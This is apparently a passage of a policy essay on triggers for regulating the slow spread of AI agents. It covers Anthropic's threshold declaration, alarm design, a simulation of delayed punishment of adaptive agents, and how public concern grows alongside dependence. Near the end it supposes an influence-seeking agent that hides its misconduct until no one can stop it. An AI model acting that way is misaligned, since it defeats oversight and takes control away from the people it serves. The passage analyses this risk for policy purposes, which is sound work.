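In the autumn, the company wrote in its draft prospectus for investors that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November the company told investors it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, it had written in its safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 that this model probably did not meet the threshold. Zinner sees no contradiction,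 because the safety document assesses a single model, while the statement to investors assesses the direction of the company's research.

This trigger came early because it counted expectations. If Anthropic had waited until it clearly observed a doubling, it might have waited a long time, since even METR, with access to internal data, could give only a wide range for the speed-up. But an expectation is a judgement, and here the developer judges itself. Anthropic did declare the threshold met, in a securities filing, where a false statement can be illegal, but rapid progress is also good news for investors. A company with more to lose from the declaration might estimate a smaller speed-up. An outside panel with access to the same data could make the judgement instead.

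The threshold also measures only how fast research moves. If progress slowed, the threshold would not be met, even while thousands of organisations kept handing responsibilities to existing agents. Policy for a slow spread therefore needs some triggers that track the use of agents.

False alarms matter as well as missed warnings. In the earlier example with a 30 percent chance of uncontrollable agents, suppose a trigger leads to a later halt in 80 percent of the cases that need one, and a needless halt adds 20 to the loss. If the trigger causes a needless halt in 10 percent of the cases where agents are controllable, the average loss under staged limits falls from 17.5 to 16.5. If it causes one in 20 percent of those cases, the loss rises to 17.9, and the country would be better off with no trigger. But if the government could recognise its mistake and lift the halt, so that a needless halt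 added only 5 to the loss, even the less accurate trigger would reduce the average loss to 15.8. A government can therefore use a more sensitive trigger if its response is easy to reverse.

### When no single step crosses a line

Better instruments won't remove the difficulty of deciding when to act on slow change. Boudreaux told RAND that there may be no clear moment when people lose their agency to AI, and Moon and Boudreaux say that no single change in gradual disempowerment looks catastrophic. Medium-sized failures, which might otherwise alert people, could also be scarce.

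Experts misjudge steady growth even when they have good figures. Winter and Bullock recall that the International Energy Agency predicted for more than a decade that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry kept growing by about 25 percent a year. At that rate, each year looks much like the last, but after ten years the industry is more than nine times as large.

One remedy is to compare the present with a fixed starting point. Suppose agents make 4 percent of a ministry's decisions today, and their share grows by 5 percentage points a year. An alarm set to respond to a rise of 10 points within one year will never sound, even when agents make more than half of the decisions, but one set to respond to a total rise of 20 points will sound in the fourth year. Moon and Boudreaux similarly recommend that organisations track over time which groups of people and AI systems can settle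 a decision.

The choice of 20 points rather than 21 is arbitrary, but so are many lines in law. Countries need a voting age, even though nobody believes that people become wise enough to vote overnight on their eighteenth birthday. An arbitrary line works as long as people agree on it before they reach it. If they wait until then to decide, each extra point will look harmless.

Another option is to set a fixed date. If an agent's permission to approve loans expired every two years, the bank would have to justify renewing it even if nothing dramatic had happened. A date is visible to everyone and can't be gamed. But it may come too early or too late, and officials may start renewing permissions as automatically as tired staff approve an agent's work.

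Rival governments have the same difficulty. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* discusses a proposal called MAIM, in which states would deter one another from racing to dominance in AI by threatening pre-emptive action. A state that made such a threat would have to decide when its rival's progress justified carrying it out. If the rival advanced in small steps, the threat might never be credible, or the two states might discover that they had different thresholds for action.

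### Responding late to agents that adapt

Even a well-chosen trigger takes time to work. Officials have to collect reports, agree on what they mean and issue orders, and by then the agents may have changed their behaviour. *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems* (Itkin, 2026) simulated this delay with 240 agents in a network of six communities. At every step, each agent chose loyal, moderate or radical behaviour. Radical behaviour brought the highest reward unless the authorities punished it, and the authorities based the level of punishment on how much misconduct they had seen some steps earlier.

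Itkin compared three kinds of agent. Fixed agents ignored the authorities. Reactive agents misbehaved whenever the latest alarm was low. Learning agents adjusted their choices based on past rewards and punishments. The table gives the share of 50 runs in which radicals exceeded 40 percent of the population at some point in the second half.

| Delay in steps | Fixed agents | Reactive agents | Learning agents |
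|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

When misconduct was low, the reactive agents misbehaved together. Punishment came late, continued after they had stopped, and had eased by the time they started again. Learning agents were steadier because they remembered earlier punishments. Delay did not affect the fixed agents because they ignored the authorities.

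A simplified version of the model has an exact limit on the delay it can tolerate before such swings begin:

π / [2·k·a·x(1 − x)·(1 − a/C)]

Here a is what an agent gains by misbehaving, C is the cost of punishment, and x is the share of misbehaving agents at which the two balance. The sharpness k is how abruptly the authorities move from tolerance to punishment. In Itkin's worked case, with k at 10, the limit is 0.47 units of time. Doubling k cuts it to about 0.25. The full simulation showed the same tendency. With learning agents and a delay of 15 steps, raising k from 3 to 40 increased the share of runs with a surge of radicals from 16 to 64 percent.

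A rule that does nothing until agents cross a line and then halts everything is about as sharp as a policy can be. Legislatures are also slow. Winter and Bullock note that the US Congress passed only 27 bills that became law in 2023. The simulations therefore give some support to a series of smaller triggers, each with a modest response that officials can order quickly.

These results are far from a forecast. Itkin's learning agents distinguished only 36 situations, and they could not communicate or plan together. The percentages also depend on the cut-off. For reactive agents at a delay of 20 steps, every run has a surge if the cut-off is 30 percent radicals, but 64 percent do if it is 50 percent. Itkin also tried authorities that learned from experience. They reduced the share of runs with a surge from 32 to 20 percent, but with so few runs the difference could be due to chance.

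The simulation omits two things that matter more for policy. The first is irreversible harm, since every simulated surge passes and the authorities get another try. If a late response can't undo the harm, a gentle response may be too weak, and a sharp one could be worth the instability. The second is agents that wait, since the simulated ones misbehave openly as soon as they expect to profit. An influence-seeking agent that waited until nobody could stop it would keep the alarm low for years, and a faster regulator would have nothing to respond to.

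### Concern grows, and so does dependence

Slow diffusion gives voters time to learn about agents firsthand. Someone who has lost a job to an agent, or spent weeks contesting a claim that one refused, may support limits without ever having thought about an AI takeover. Such voters would mostly object to how firms use AI, so politicians would probably regulate use and leave training alone. That would disappoint people who fear a sudden takeover, but rules on use fit the danger much better if AI spreads slowly.

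Lobbying doesn't always defeat such concern. In June 2025 Congress considered barring states from enforcing their own AI laws for ten years, and the Senate removed the measure 99 to 1. Bullock thinks companies might prefer a competent regulator if public demand for rules surged. That seems right for reporting duties that a company can meet by sending an email, but it is less likely for limits on its most profitable products.

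Concern can also lead to bad policy. Winter and Bullock believe that overregulation of nuclear power has probably caused hundreds of thousands of deaths, because countries burned dirtier fuels instead. With AI, people may blame a serious incident on the criminals or foreign state behind the agent, and conclude that their own country needs more powerful agents to defend itself. Officials who had already studied the risks would be more likely to direct the reaction at the actual cause.

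While concern about agents grows, more people come to depend on them. Firms reorganise around agents, suppliers earn enough to pay for better lobbyists, and pension funds own shares in both. Suppose voters would give up 1 percent of national income today to remove agents from essential work, and another 0.5 percent for each year their concern grows. Suppose also that removal would cost 1.5 percent today and that this cost doubles every five years. Voters would then be willing to pay from about the second year until the tenth. After that, the cost would exceed what they were willing to pay, even though their concern was still growing. If the cost doubled every three years, they would never be willing to pay it.

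These numbers are also invented, and concern could just as well jump after an accident or fade as people get used to agents. But the cost applies to taking work away from agents that already do it. Barring them from a role they don't yet have costs much less, and no supplier yet earns money from that role. Legislators can therefore often pass such a rule before the public is very worried, if someone has identified the role in time.
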